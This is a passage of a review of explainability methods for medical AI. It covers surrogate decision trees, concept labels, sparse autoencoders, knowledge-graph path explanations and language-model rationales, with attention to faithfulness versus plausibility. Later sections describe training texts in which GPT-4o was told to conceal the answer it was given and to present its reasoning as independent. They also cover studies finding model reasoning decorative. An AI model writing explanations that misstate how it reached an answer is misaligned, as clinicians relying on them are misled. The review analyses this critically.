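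The improvement on the first two tasks did not clearly differ between loans and heart disease. In the statistical analysis, answers on the empowerment task were more accurate only for the loan trees. The study used only twelve trees, three of each kind for each subject, so one unusually clear or confusing tree could have affected the averages. The researchers allowed for the size and shape of the trees, but the two kinds of tree also used different features, some of which may be easier to think about.

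The study measured how well volunteers understood the trees, not the networks. It counted an answer as correct if it followed from the tree. If a tree predicted heart disease for a patient and the network did not, a volunteer who answered "heart disease" would have been scored as correct despite being wrong about the network's prediction.

### High fidelity for the wrong reason

The main objection to these methods is that an ontology can make a surrogate easier to read while moving it further from the model. Researchers can reply that they would notice this because they measure fidelity. On the loan data, average fidelity was 92.75% for Trepan and 92.64% for Trepan Reloaded. On the heart data, it was 89.25% for Trepan and 88.17% for Trepan Reloaded. Confalonieri and colleagues argue that in many applications the gain in understanding outweighs a loss of about one percentage point.

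That is a good answer to the worry that the tree's predictions will differ from the network's, but it doesn't establish whether the tree shows why the network made its predictions. The loan trees that could not use credit history agreed with the network almost as often as those that could. The network may have hardly used credit history, or other features may have served as proxies for it, and fidelity alone can't show which.

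The allergy case shows that a surrogate can agree with a model on nearly every order and still misstate the model's reasons. Suppose a black-box model flags all amoxicillin orders from an allergy clinic and only those orders. Of 1,000 orders, 100 come from the clinic, and 95 of those patients have a recorded penicillin allergy, as do 10 of the other 900. A surrogate with the rule "flag the order if the patient has a recorded penicillin allergy" would disagree with the model on 15 orders: 5 from the clinic and 10 from elsewhere. Its fidelity would be 98.5%. Physicians would approve of the rule, but the model flags orders by clinic and does not use allergies.

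Changing the input would expose this. If somebody deleted a clinic patient's allergy entry and reran the model, it would still flag the order. Doctor XAI similarly removes codes and reruns the network, which makes its rules more credible than rules fitted only to existing records. But it removes only diagnosis codes, so it would never test the effect of the clinic's name in a model that also used that as an input.

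The tree's 88.17% fidelity to the heart disease network is an average, so a physician can't tell from it whether the two agree about a particular patient. They disagree about roughly one patient in eight, and for those patients the tree explains a prediction that the network did not make. Software could compare the two outputs and withhold the explanation when they differ.

A hospital could avoid the problem by using the tree to make the predictions, because the tree's path would then be the actual reason for each one. But the trees were much less accurate on the heart data. The network was right in 94.65% of test cases, the Trepan trees in 86.02% and the Trepan Reloaded trees in 82.80%. That gap is a reason to keep the network, but it also suggests that the trees don't capture everything the network learned.

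An ontology's vocabulary can also exclude the real reason for a model's prediction when the input is an image. *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* describes software for chest X-rays that applies an ontology after the model has made its prediction. The software compares a heatmap of the areas that influenced the model with outlines of the organs, then uses the ontology to turn the result into a finding such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Every explanation therefore refers to anatomy. If the model had relied on a label printed in the corner of the image, the ontology would presumably have no finding for it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, lists restriction to a predefined medical vocabulary among the limitations of one system for breast tumours.

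### Concepts inside the network

Surrogates use only a model's inputs and outputs. Other methods look at a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a case, and try to match them to concepts.

de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, did this with pictures of toy trains. They had three networks that recognised different types of train and an ontology that defined those types by features such as passenger cars. For each concept, they trained a small classifier, called a mapping network, to detect it from the main network's activations. This took 1,000 labelled pictures per concept. A reasoner then combined the detected concepts with the ontology to produce a justification for the main network's output.

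The mapping networks generally worked best for concepts that mattered to the main network's task, which suggests that the main network did represent those concepts. But a concept can be detectable in the activations without being a reason for the output. "Long train" was easy to detect in one network, although it was irrelevant to that network's task according to the ontology, because most trains of the relevant type in the data happened to be long.

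The justification is logically valid, but the network did not reach its output by applying the ontology. In the clinic example, a mapping network might detect "penicillin allergy" in the activations because most of the clinic's patients have one, and the reasoner would correctly derive the alert from it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this issue and compare their justifications to a person's descriptions of a shape in two different coordinate systems. Neither description may match what went on in the person's head, but both are "meaningful and plausible, which is often enough". That may be enough for toy trains, but a physician deciding whether to override an alert needs to know what the alert depended on.

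Concept induction works in the opposite direction, starting with a neuron. The program collects images that activate the neuron and images that do not, then searches a background ontology for a concept that separates the two sets, to use as the neuron's label. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), which is not medical, tests the label on new images of the concept and accepts it if at least 80% activate the neuron. This check is useful because a label can fail it. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) points out that earlier concept-induction labels identified objects but not the visual properties that activated the neuron.

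Single neurons are hard to label because several may respond to the same concept, and one may respond to several unrelated concepts (*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, 2025). Many recent medical projects therefore use a sparse autoencoder, which converts the neurons' activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning.

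In *MedConcept*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) used an ontology to explain a model for abdominal CT scans. They took medical terms from the Unified Medical Language System, added synonyms with ChatGPT, and named each of the model's features after the term whose vector was closest to the feature's own. The procedure has no minimum similarity, so even a feature with no medical meaning gets a medical name. They checked the names by having a language model compare those of the 25 most active features for each scan with the radiologist's report. On one dataset, the language model judged about 30–35% of the names to be supported by the report in the median case. On the other, it judged fewer than 10% to be supported and more than 80% to be contradicted or unsupported.

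Haque and colleagues note that radiologists leave many findings out of their reports, so an unsupported concept may still be visible in the scan. This defence is fair, but it means the test cannot establish that the names are right. The researchers describe the summaries as suitable for physicians to inspect and leave validation with clinicians to future work.

*MedSAE* (2025) uses a language model instead of an ontology to name the features of a chest X-ray model. One of the best-scoring names, with a detection accuracy of 0.82, combines three separate findings (severe pulmonary oedema, air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema). *MedSAE* also notes that medical experts still need to check the results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies in which clinicians tried concept-based explanations from other systems. In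 the largest, 46 participants judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases, which is evidence of plausibility.

A feature can have a consistent meaning only in a loose sense. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that, in one layer of a model of patient records, 92.2% of the features drew most of their activity from a single category. The categories were as broad as "laboratory test" or "medication", so a feature could meet this criterion while responding to dozens of unrelated drugs.

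A separate test is needed to show whether a feature affects the prediction. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) examined a model that predicts deaths in intensive care and found that 385 of 479 features were statistically associated with whether patients died. Some corresponded to recognisable conditions such as acute kidney injury, but kidney injury is associated with death whether or not the model uses it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows, for language models, that a feature with a stronger statistical signal need not have a larger effect on the output when researchers switch it off. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It found that ten features were enough to recover 87.8% of the performance of medical image models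 on later tasks, so those features carry much of the useful information, although a language model judged their meanings.

Developers can also make the named features part of the calculation. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* describes "visible" neural networks, in which each hidden unit stands for a term in a biological ontology and receives input only from the units for terms below it. The ontology therefore shapes the prediction, but training sets the strength of each connection, so a unit's output may not measure the process it is named after.

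*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) describes a similar approach without an ontology, used in software that finds medical texts to answer a question. The software ranks texts by comparing their sparse features with those of the question, so the features it displays are the ones that produced the ranking. With 128 or 256 active features per text, it kept at least 94% of the ranking quality of a version without that limit. One test question asked which laboratory tests newborns on retinoid drugs need, and how often, but a passage with the answer ranked only 23rd. Features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured a worse passage that mentioned all three explicitly, and they outweighed "infant health", which favoured the passage with the answer.

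## Explanations as paths through a knowledge graph

Some models learn from a knowledge graph, so the graph contributes to the prediction as well as the explanation, whereas surrogate models and concept labels add medical knowledge after a model has learned from something else. A model that learns from a graph usually predicts a missing link, for example that a certain drug treats a certain disease. The software then gives a path explanation, which is a chain of relations in the graph that connects the drug to the disease.

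Much of this work concerns drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) describe TxGNN, which ranks 7,957 drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. They trained it on a version of PrimeKG. A website, the TxGNN Explorer, shows each prediction with its paths. According to the Kempner Institute's *With TxGNN, Kempner Researchers Introduce an AI “Dr. House” to Find Treatments*, the designers made it for clinicians who do research, so its users are mostly looking for drugs worth studying rather than treating a particular patient.

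### How a model scores a link

TxGNN represents every node as a vector of initially random numbers. In each round of calculation, a node receives a message from every neighbour. The message is the neighbour's vector multiplied by weights for the relation that joins them. The program averages the messages for each type of relation and adds these averages to the node's own vector. After several rounds, a drug's vector depends on the proteins the drug acts on, the diseases linked to those proteins, and nodes further away in the graph.

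To score a possible link of type *r* between disease *i* and drug *j*, the program combines their vectors, *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, with a vector of weights for that relation, *w*ᵣ:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = Σ *h*ᵢ*w*ᵣ*h*ⱼ

The sum runs over matching positions in the three vectors. Suppose each vector had only two numbers: (1, −1) for the disease, (2, 1) for the drug and (1, 0.5) for the relation "treats". Then *s* = (1 × 1 × 2) + (−1 × 0.5 × 1) = 1.5, and *p* is about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights so that known links score close to 1 and false ones close to 0.

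Diseases without treatments often have few links of any kind, so their vectors contain little information. TxGNN therefore mixes in the vectors of similar diseases, those that share genes, symptoms or other neighbours. In Huang and colleagues' formula, a disease with no links of the relevant kind gets 90% of its final vector from similar diseases, and one with many gets about 20%.

A program can score a disease for a patient in much the same way. *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KPI, a system designed for patients' own descriptions of their symptoms. KPI turns the description and details such as age into one vector, then predicts the disease whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the patient's.

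To give a reason in medical terms, the software has to go back to the graph and find a path through it, because a number such as 0.82 or a cosine similarity doesn't show which genes or symptoms are involved.

### What each link asserts

In a published view of the Explorer, a two-link path connects the antipsychotic clozapine to unipolar depression through HTR2C, the gene for a serotonin receptor.

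| Link | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clozapine targets HTR2C | The drug acts on the protein that this gene codes for | Whether it activates or blocks the protein, how strongly, and whether this is how the drug works |
| HTR2C is associated with unipolar depression | Some evidence connects the gene with the disease | Whether the gene contributes to the disease, and whether more or less of its activity would help |

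Both links can be true even if clozapine does nothing for depression or makes it worse, because "targets" and "is associated with" do not together imply "treats". By contrast, "this order is for amoxicillin" and "amoxicillin is a penicillin" do imply that the order is for a penicillin. TxGNN also predicts contraindications, and the same path would fit a warning against clozapine just as well as a recommendation.

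One of Huang and colleagues' examples has this ambiguity. For Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that delays speech and development, TxGNN ranked the sleeping pill zolpidem first. The path runs through GABRG2, part of the receptor through which zolpidem sedates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a sedative looks like a poor choice for an underactive brain, but anecdotal reports and some clinical studies describe zolpidem temporarily waking people with severe brain injuries. Those reports and studies are the reason to take the idea seriously, since the path only identifies the receptor.

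The longer the path, the more of the explanation the reader has to supply. TxGNN predicted that amyl nitrite could treat a rare disorder in which a mutation in the gene AVPR2 makes the body retain water. The path goes from the disorder to AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, to the gene NPR1 and finally to the drug. Huang and colleagues explain that more NPR1 activity would help the body excrete water and could offset the faulty AVPR2. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the direction of each effect comes from their knowledge of physiology, not from the path. The path also passes through heart failure, which the patient may not have.

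Some designers respond by using only causal links. The survey *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026) describes a graph for diabetic kidney disease that contains only causal statements, taken from the medical literature and reference works. For each visit, the software retrieves paths of up to three links that are relevant to the patient's record. This removes the ambiguity about whether a link is causal, but it doesn't establish that the cause operated in this patient. Diabetes can damage kidneys, but a particular patient's kidneys may have failed for another reason.

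### Masking links in TxGNN

TxGNN's Explainer looks for the links that the model's predictions depend on. For every link, a small neural network calculates a value between 0 and 1. If the value is 0.5 or less, the Explainer masks the link by replacing its message with a fixed vector. Huang and colleagues trained these networks to mask as many links as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original ones. The remaining links form the paths shown on the screen. Users can raise or lower the threshold with a slider to see fewer or more paths.

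The Explainer selects links by their effect on the model's output, so its paths are more likely to reflect how the model made a prediction than paths found by searching for any route between two nodes. Huang and colleagues also tested this selection, measuring predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which approaches 1 as a model ranks true links above false ones.

| Links the model could use | Average share of links | Score |
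|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Those with a value above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
| Those with a value below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

The model did almost as well with about a seventh of the links, and much worse with only the remaining links. In further tests, adding or removing the highest-rated links had a large effect. When the researchers altered the graph at random, the ratings changed less than those of three other explanation methods.

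This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than most medical knowledge graph projects offer, but it concerns the surviving links as a group. The graph has about 8 million links, so the surviving 14.9% amount to about 1.2 million, while a user reads only a handful of paths. Testing one of those paths would require masking only its links, rescoring the same drug and disease, and checking whether the prediction changed. It might not change, because other paths could carry the same information.

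The masks also apply to messages that travel along links, whereas the model uses the vectors of similar diseases in a separate step. For a disease with no known drugs, most of the final vector comes from that step. A path from the disease to the drug may therefore leave out much of what produced the score, and Huang and colleagues built the model for these diseases.

### Twelve experts and sixteen predictions

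*Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, a 2024 paper, found only two earlier papers on helping people understand explanations of graph neural networks. One was the design study behind the Explorer, in which users preferred paths to two other ways of displaying the explanations.

Huang and colleagues then tested the Explorer with five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists, recruited through personal contacts, Slack channels and mailing lists. Each participant judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct, and rated their confidence in each judgement. For some predictions they saw paths, and for others only the drug and the model's confidence score. The researchers varied the order and the conditions across participants.

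| | Without paths | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54.2% | 79.2% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds |

Eleven of the twelve agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. The rise in correct judgements was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044), and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes.

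Because 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, a participant who agreed with all of them without reading a path would have scored 75%, so 75% is the baseline for judging the 79.2%. The paths may have helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, or they may have made people more willing to agree, and the overall averages are consistent with both. Separate accuracy figures for the 12 correct predictions and the 4 wrong ones would show which happened, since persuasion alone would raise accuracy on the correct predictions and lower it on the wrong ones.

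Participants also spent about three times as long on a prediction when they had paths to read. Huang and colleagues list time efficiency among the Explorer's strengths, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The extra time may be acceptable, since someone choosing a drug to study for years can spare 40 seconds. But it makes it harder to tell whether the paths or the additional thought improved the judgements. Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot and say that a larger one should include more kinds of expert.

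### Paths that make the prediction and paths found afterwards

In some systems the path produces the prediction. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita, 2025) describes REx, which trains a program called an agent to walk through the graph. The agent starts at a drug and chooses one link after another without being given the target disease. It receives a reward if it arrives at a disease that the drug treats, and a larger one if the nodes along the way are informative. When the trained agent walks from a new drug to a disease, the path shows the steps that led to the prediction. It does not show why the agent chose each link, because a neural network makes those choices.

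Nunes and colleagues also propose using REx to check hypotheses from other models, but this advantage disappears in that case. They say a path has "fidelity", or is "faithful to the hypothesis", which in effect means that it reaches the right disease. A path can therefore have fidelity regardless of what the other model did.

*ECKO* (Silva, Faria and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 ontologies and 74 datasets into a knowledge graph to explain a neural network that recommends drugs for kidney cancer. First, two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate which of the patient's genes contributed most to the recommendation. Then a search algorithm finds several of the shortest paths between each of those genes and the drug, and ranks them by how informative their nodes are. Silva and colleagues took the ranking from REx but not the agent, which would have needed too much computing power on a graph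 of this size.

The first part uses the network's own inputs and outputs, so it can be at least roughly faithful. The second part needs only the names of a gene and a drug. In the published example, a path through regulatory processes and inhibitors connects the gene CRYAB to the drug sunitinib. The path would be the same whether the network relied on CRYAB because of that connection or because the gene happened to be more active in patients at one hospital.

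Silva and colleagues discussed six example explanation paths from ECKO in six focus groups with 26 specialists, including clinicians, biomedical researchers and bioinformaticians. The groups preferred paths that showed the underlying biology explicitly, and their comments also favoured brevity and clinical relevance. These opinions about presentation are useful, but nobody measured whether a path helped a clinician understand a recommendation or reject a bad one.

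KPI falls in between, because the graph shapes its predictions but the explanation is generated afterwards. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to turn disease descriptions into a graph, from which KPI learns its disease vectors. The graph usually matters to the prediction. When they replaced these vectors with ones that started as random numbers, the model's ranking score for lung cancer fell from 0.914 to 0.805, although the score for coronary heart disease rose slightly.

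KPI retrieves the part of the graph used in its explanation only after predicting a disease, because the search starts from that disease. It takes the concepts within two links of the disease and weights them by their relevance to the patient's words. A language model then writes an explanation of fewer than 50 words from the patient's description and these relations.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a patient has a stuffy nose, a sore throat, a cough and a recent fever, and says there seems to be "phlegm in my respiratory tract". KPI matches this phrase to the concept of wet cough, which a program that only compared words would probably miss. It predicts pneumonia, and its explanation cites the fever, cough, sore throat and phlegm. All of these would also fit a cold, which Google's Gemini predicted from the same description. If KPI had predicted a cold, it would have retrieved the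 relations around "cold" and explained that instead. The match to wet cough also leaves out the patient's complaint of being unable to cough the phlegm up.

Four licensed physicians rated 60 of KPI's explanations from 0 to 5. The averages were 4.3 for medical soundness, 4.1 for fit to the patient's description and 4.2 for clarity. These ratings are good evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful. The study did not ask patients what they thought of the explanations, although the system uses patients' words.

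### Too many paths

ECKO produced explanations for all 296 test patients and for each of their most relevant genes. Silva and colleagues present this as a success, but ECKO's graph has more than 112 million entities, and a path between two nodes is easy to find in a large graph. PrimeKG, a smaller graph, has 4 million links and roughly 130,000 nodes. Since each link has two ends, a node has about 63 links on average. If no two routes led to the same node, three steps from a typical node would reach 63³, or about 250,000 nodes, nearly twice as many as the graph contains. Real routes overlap a great deal, so the true reach is smaller, but the existence of a short path is still weak evidence of anything. A fair test would pair each drug with randomly chosen genes and see how often the search found paths that specialists thought were as convincing as ECKO's explanations.

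Searches that start from a few drugs can spread just as widely. *Knowledge graph analytics platform with LINCS and IDG for Parkinson's disease* followed paths from known Parkinson's drugs to the genes they affect and produced a ranked list of 641 genes.

Many of the paths for a single prediction are correct but uninformative. Nunes and colleagues give the example that sunitinib is a cancer drug, cancer drugs treat cancer, and kidney cancer is a cancer. On PrimeKG, REx often produced paths made up entirely of drugs and the diseases they treat. Such a path shows only that drugs with one use in common may share another, which is a reasonable basis for investigation but doesn't describe a mechanism. On Hetionet, another medical graph, REx favoured paths through side effects. One explanation supports using vincristine for blood cancer partly on the grounds that it can damage hearing, as the related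 drug vinblastine can.

Well-connected nodes, or hubs, make this worse because many routes run through them. TxGNN proposed the acne drug tretinoin for Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and one of the paths goes through albumin. Huang and colleagues count this as consistent with medical evidence, since albumin transports tretinoin and some subtypes of the syndrome have been linked to a mutation in the albumin gene. But albumin transports many drugs in the blood, and the same route would connect the syndrome to any of them.

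A node can also become a hub because researchers have studied it more than others. Nunes and colleagues try to correct for hubs with information content, which is higher for nodes with fewer links:

IC(*v*) = −log(deg(*v*) / |*G*|)

Here deg(*v*) is the number of links that node *v* has, and |*G*| is the number of links in the whole graph. With logarithms to base 10 and 4 million links in the graph, a gene with 40,000 links would have an information content of 2, and one with 40 links would have 5. REx rewards the agent for paths whose nodes have a high average information content. It first groups similar concepts to allow for uneven research, so that a disease does not look better connected just because the graph lists many variants of it.

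The correction, a reward for informative nodes, helped on two of the three graphs that Nunes and colleagues tried. They scored predictions by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right disease comes first, ½ when it comes second, and so on. The reward raised the score from 0.392 to 0.427 on Hetionet, and from 0.244 to 0.278 on OREGANO, a graph designed for drug repurposing. On PrimeKG the score was 0.376 with or without it. Grouping concepts without counting each type of relation separately gave 0.370 on Hetionet, lower than the 0.391 without any grouping.

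These scores measure the predictions rather than the explanations. Two life sciences graduates rated ten pairs of explanations and preferred REx to an older method every time, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. Counting links also has a limit in principle, because it cannot show why a node has many links or few. A gene may have thousands because it really does take part in many diseases, and a rare node may be rare because nobody has confirmed it.

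Even after filtering, REx found an average of 12 relevant paths per prediction on Hetionet. It groups them by type, keeps the most informative path of each type and merges these into one diagram. The rationale is that a disease process often involves several factors. This is reasonable for a researcher with time to study the diagram, but a clinician who doubts one of the paths still cannot tell whether the prediction depends on it.

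### Missing paths

The opposite failure is a good prediction with no path to explain it. REx placed the right disease among its first ten answers in 61% of cases on Hetionet and 54% on PrimeKG. Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that the graph may lack the relevant knowledge or that the scientific evidence may not exist, but the screen would look the same in both cases.

Medical knowledge graphs have some predictable gaps. Huang and colleagues say they may contain too little about which genetic variants cause disease and about how microbes interact with the body, which matters for drugs against infections. Silva and colleagues collected ECKO's ontologies in November 2021, so it may lack later discoveries. Failed mappings also leave gaps. Huang and colleagues suggest automatic updates and estimates of uncertainty, which would help more with old data than with questions nobody has studied.

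Gaps also make it hard to judge a surprising prediction. In *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, the researchers checked the top ten drugs for each of 15 diseases and found no reported association for 51.3% of the pairs. Some of these pairs may be discoveries, as the researchers suggest, but others are presumably mistakes, and a path made of true links can accompany either.

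Many of these paths can't be checked against known answers. According to the Parkinson's project, complex diseases have no standard list of causal genes to compare results with. Laboratory data can be used instead. *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological evidence generation in drug discovery* describes a filter that automatically removes uninformative paths. For Fragile X syndrome, a genetic disorder, the remaining paths correlated strongly with changes in gene activity that the drugs produced in experiments. This supports the biology better than a panel's approval does, because the experiments could have contradicted the paths.

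## Explanations written by language models from a knowledge graph

A language model can turn a path through a knowledge graph into a paragraph explaining what its links mean together, which readers would otherwise have to work out themselves. KPI, which predicts diseases from patients' own descriptions, uses a language model this way after making its prediction. In other systems, the language model also makes the prediction. A paragraph is easier to read than a path, but a language model can write an equally fluent one when the prediction is wrong.

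### Retrieval, training and rewording

Developers combine language models with graphs in three main ways, and each ties the text to the output differently.

With retrieval, software looks up relevant facts in the graph and adds them to the prompt, the text given to the language model. The model then writes both the answer and the explanation. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe one such system, DR.KNOWS, which takes a clinician's note, finds related paths in a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, and adds selected paths to the prompt to guide the diagnosis. The facts can influence the answer because they come before it, but the model may ignore them. Suppose the prompt about Anna's order includes "amoxicillin is a penicillin". The model would probably warn about her allergy without the graph, because its training data contained that fact many times.

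Developers can train a language model on examples of reasoning built around graph paths until it produces similar text. The link between explanation and prediction is weaker with this method, since the model can learn the style of the reasoning without basing its predictions on what the reasoning mentions.

In rewording, a program determines the output by fixed steps and records them, and the language model only turns the record into prose. The text is faithful if the record is complete and the wording matches it. Somebody has to check the wording against the record, because a language model can misreport it, as the one in MetaExplainer often did.

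### How the Emory study made its training texts

Wang and colleagues used the training approach to predict whether a patient would have a given disease at the next hospital visit. They matched diagnosis codes to PrimeKG, then had GPT-4o choose, for each of ten diseases, up to eight relevant codes and up to five short paths from those codes to the disease. Every patient assessed for pneumonia therefore gets the same paths. Only the patient's codes differ, including which of the relevant ones are present.

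GPT-4o then wrote a reasoning text for each training case from a prompt containing the patient's codes, the paths and the true outcome at the next visit. It was instructed to reason "as if you are independently determining" the answer, to work in the paths as though it had discovered them, and to mention neither the paths nor the outcome it had received. If its conclusion contradicted the outcome, it was to write something like "Wait, there might be something wrong" and revise the text. It was also instructed not to assume that the supplied answer was correct, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to revise.

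Wang and colleagues kept a text only if its final "yes" or "no" matched the outcome. This filter removes wrong conclusions but not bad reasoning that leads to the correct answer, and GPT-4o was given the correct answer in its prompt. A text that listed the patient's kidney disease as the decisive reason for a later heart attack could pass whether or not the disease contributed to it.

Some of the medical judgement in the texts came from the prompt rather than the graph. For example, the prompt told the model to predict "no" for three of the ten target diseases (heart attacks, shock and gastrointestinal bleeding) unless the record showed that the problem was continuing or recurring.

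These texts are misleading by design about how GPT-4o reached its conclusions, because they leave out the answer it was given. Wang and colleagues used them to train two small models, LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma with 7 billion. When these models make a prediction, they receive the patient's codes and the graph evidence but not the outcome, and they write their reasoning before they answer. Their explanations could therefore be faithful, but the study did not test whether the reasoning affects the answer.

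### Accuracy with and without the graph

The main score was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who gets the disease than for one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for models trained on 1,000 visits and for LLaMA before training.

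| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, graph-guided texts, filtered | 0.700 | 85.4% | 0.406 |
| LLaMA, graph-guided texts, unfiltered | 0.659 | 84.9% | 0.402 |
| LLaMA, texts without the graph, filtered | 0.664 | 86.1% | 0.436 |
| LLaMA before training | 0.560 | 47.1% | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.687 | 72.8% | 0.124 |

The graph raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.70, so it seems to have helped the model rank patients by risk. But the version without the graph had higher accuracy and F1 on yes-or-no answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that adjusting the cut-off between "yes" and "no" for each disease would improve those scores.

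Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, came within 0.013 of the best AUROC, and with 400 training visits it was slightly ahead (0.669 against 0.668). Its margin of error was about 0.01, and the paper gives none for the language models, so their lead over logistic regression may be noise, and the gain from the graph is also uncertain. The language models had much better F1 scores, partly because logistic regression rarely predicted a disease at the standard cut-off.

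These models are small, so their scores do not indicate how well the strongest current models could do on the same task. Comparing the versions with and without the graph is still informative because they differ only in the graph.

Wang and colleagues then ran the trained models, without further training, on 36,611 patients with type 2 diabetes from Emory's hospitals to predict cardiovascular disease within a year of the diabetes diagnosis. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 40% before training to 77% after training on 1,000 visits, which the abstract presents as successful transfer. But its AUROC was only 0.53, barely better than chance at ranking patients by risk, and Gemma's was 0.48, no better than chance.

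Accuracy can rise like this when a model answers "no" more often and most patients do not have the event. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute the gain to a changed decision rule rather than better ranking, although they still conclude that what the models learned generalises. The AUROC matters more for a reader of the explanations, because a model that ranks patients little better than chance still writes a step-by-step clinical argument for each of them.

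### What 115 preferences can show

Two clinical raters compared the trained LLaMA model with the untrained one on 115 cases. A professor with a medical degree rated 65, and an MD/PhD student rated the other 50. For each case, the rater saw a summary of the patient's record, the true outcome, and both models' predictions and reasoning, without being told which model was which.

| Question | Preferred the graph-guided model |
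|---|---|
| Is the text clear and coherent? | 96.5% |
| Does it cover the relevant evidence? | 94.8% |
| Is it medically correct and sound? | 98.3% |

The raters said the graph-guided texts more often presented the evidence in chronological order and picked out meaningful risk factors. They called the untrained model "trigger-happy" because it predicted disease from weak signs.

Preferences this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance, but they can't be attributed to the graph alone, because the preferred model had the graph, the training and the filter, while the comparison model had none of them. Wang and colleagues had already built a model trained on filtered texts without the graph, which would have been the right comparison, but they did not show its explanations to the raters.

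Showing raters the true outcome made the comparison more uneven. If the 115 cases were typical, the trained model was right and the untrained one wrong in at least 38% of them (85.4% minus 47.1%). The raters could see this each time, and were instructed to judge correctness by whether the text was consistent with the outcome. A well-argued text with the wrong prediction would have lost to a thinly argued one with the right prediction. A clinician using the system would not know the outcome.

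The two raters also judged the same 55 cases so that the researchers could measure their agreement. The paper prints only symbols (κ with a subscript) where the agreement values should be.

The ratings are reasonable evidence that two medically trained people found the graph-guided texts more plausible than the alternative. Like the physicians' ratings of KPI, they are not evidence of faithfulness, because the raters saw nothing that showed what produced a prediction.

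*TRIAGE* (2026) describes a language model system that predicts risk from patients' measurements over time, and it includes the kind of test the Emory study lacks. For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased measurements that the written rationale cited and ran the model again. As they erased more, agreement between the new and original predictions fell until it was below chance. Erasing the same number of measurements at random hardly changed the predictions, so lack of data alone doesn't explain the drop. The test shows that the predictions depended on the cited measurements, but not that each measurement mattered for the reason the rationale gave.

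TRIAGE used no knowledge graph, but the same test would suit the Emory models. Researchers could delete the codes that an explanation cites, or replace the five paths with paths for another disease, and see whether the prediction changes.

### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but the answer may not depend on it. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether it does, using medical exam questions and 14 models. They edited the reasoning, for example by deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, and had the model continue from the edited version. Accuracy typically did not change. It also did not fall when they stopped asking for reasoning.

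They also edited the questions. One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and LLaMA-3.1, in the size that Wang and colleagues used, correctly answered acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's reasoning was still about acute mountain sickness and its answer stayed the same. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer.

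Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model that kept its answer after an edit was not necessarily wrong. It is more worrying that the model's reasoning often left out the change, because clinicians read the reasoning to find out which facts the model took into account.

Most of these models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answers followed a similar pattern, but could not examine those models' reasoning. None of the models used a graph or had the Emory training, so the result can't replace a test of the Emory explanations, though it is a good reason to run one.

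Selecting for correct outcomes may make explanations less faithful to the evidence. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model that chooses what evidence to retrieve, and reports that rewarding it only for correct answers made its text less faithful to that evidence. Wang and colleagues' filter also selects only by outcome, but it may not have the same effect, because their models do not control their own retrieval and *MedAgent-R1* attributes the problem to that control.

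### Removing and falsifying graph facts

When a system retrieves graph facts into the prompt, researchers can change the facts and see whether the answer changes. Removing a fact is the simpler test, but it can mislead. If they remove "amoxicillin is a penicillin" and the model still warns about Anna's order, the model may have used the same fact from its training. Replacing the fact with a false one separates the two sources better. If they write instead that amoxicillin is a macrolide and the warning disappears, the answer depended on the prompt. If the warning stays, it came from somewhere else, and an explanation that attributes it to the graph is wrong.

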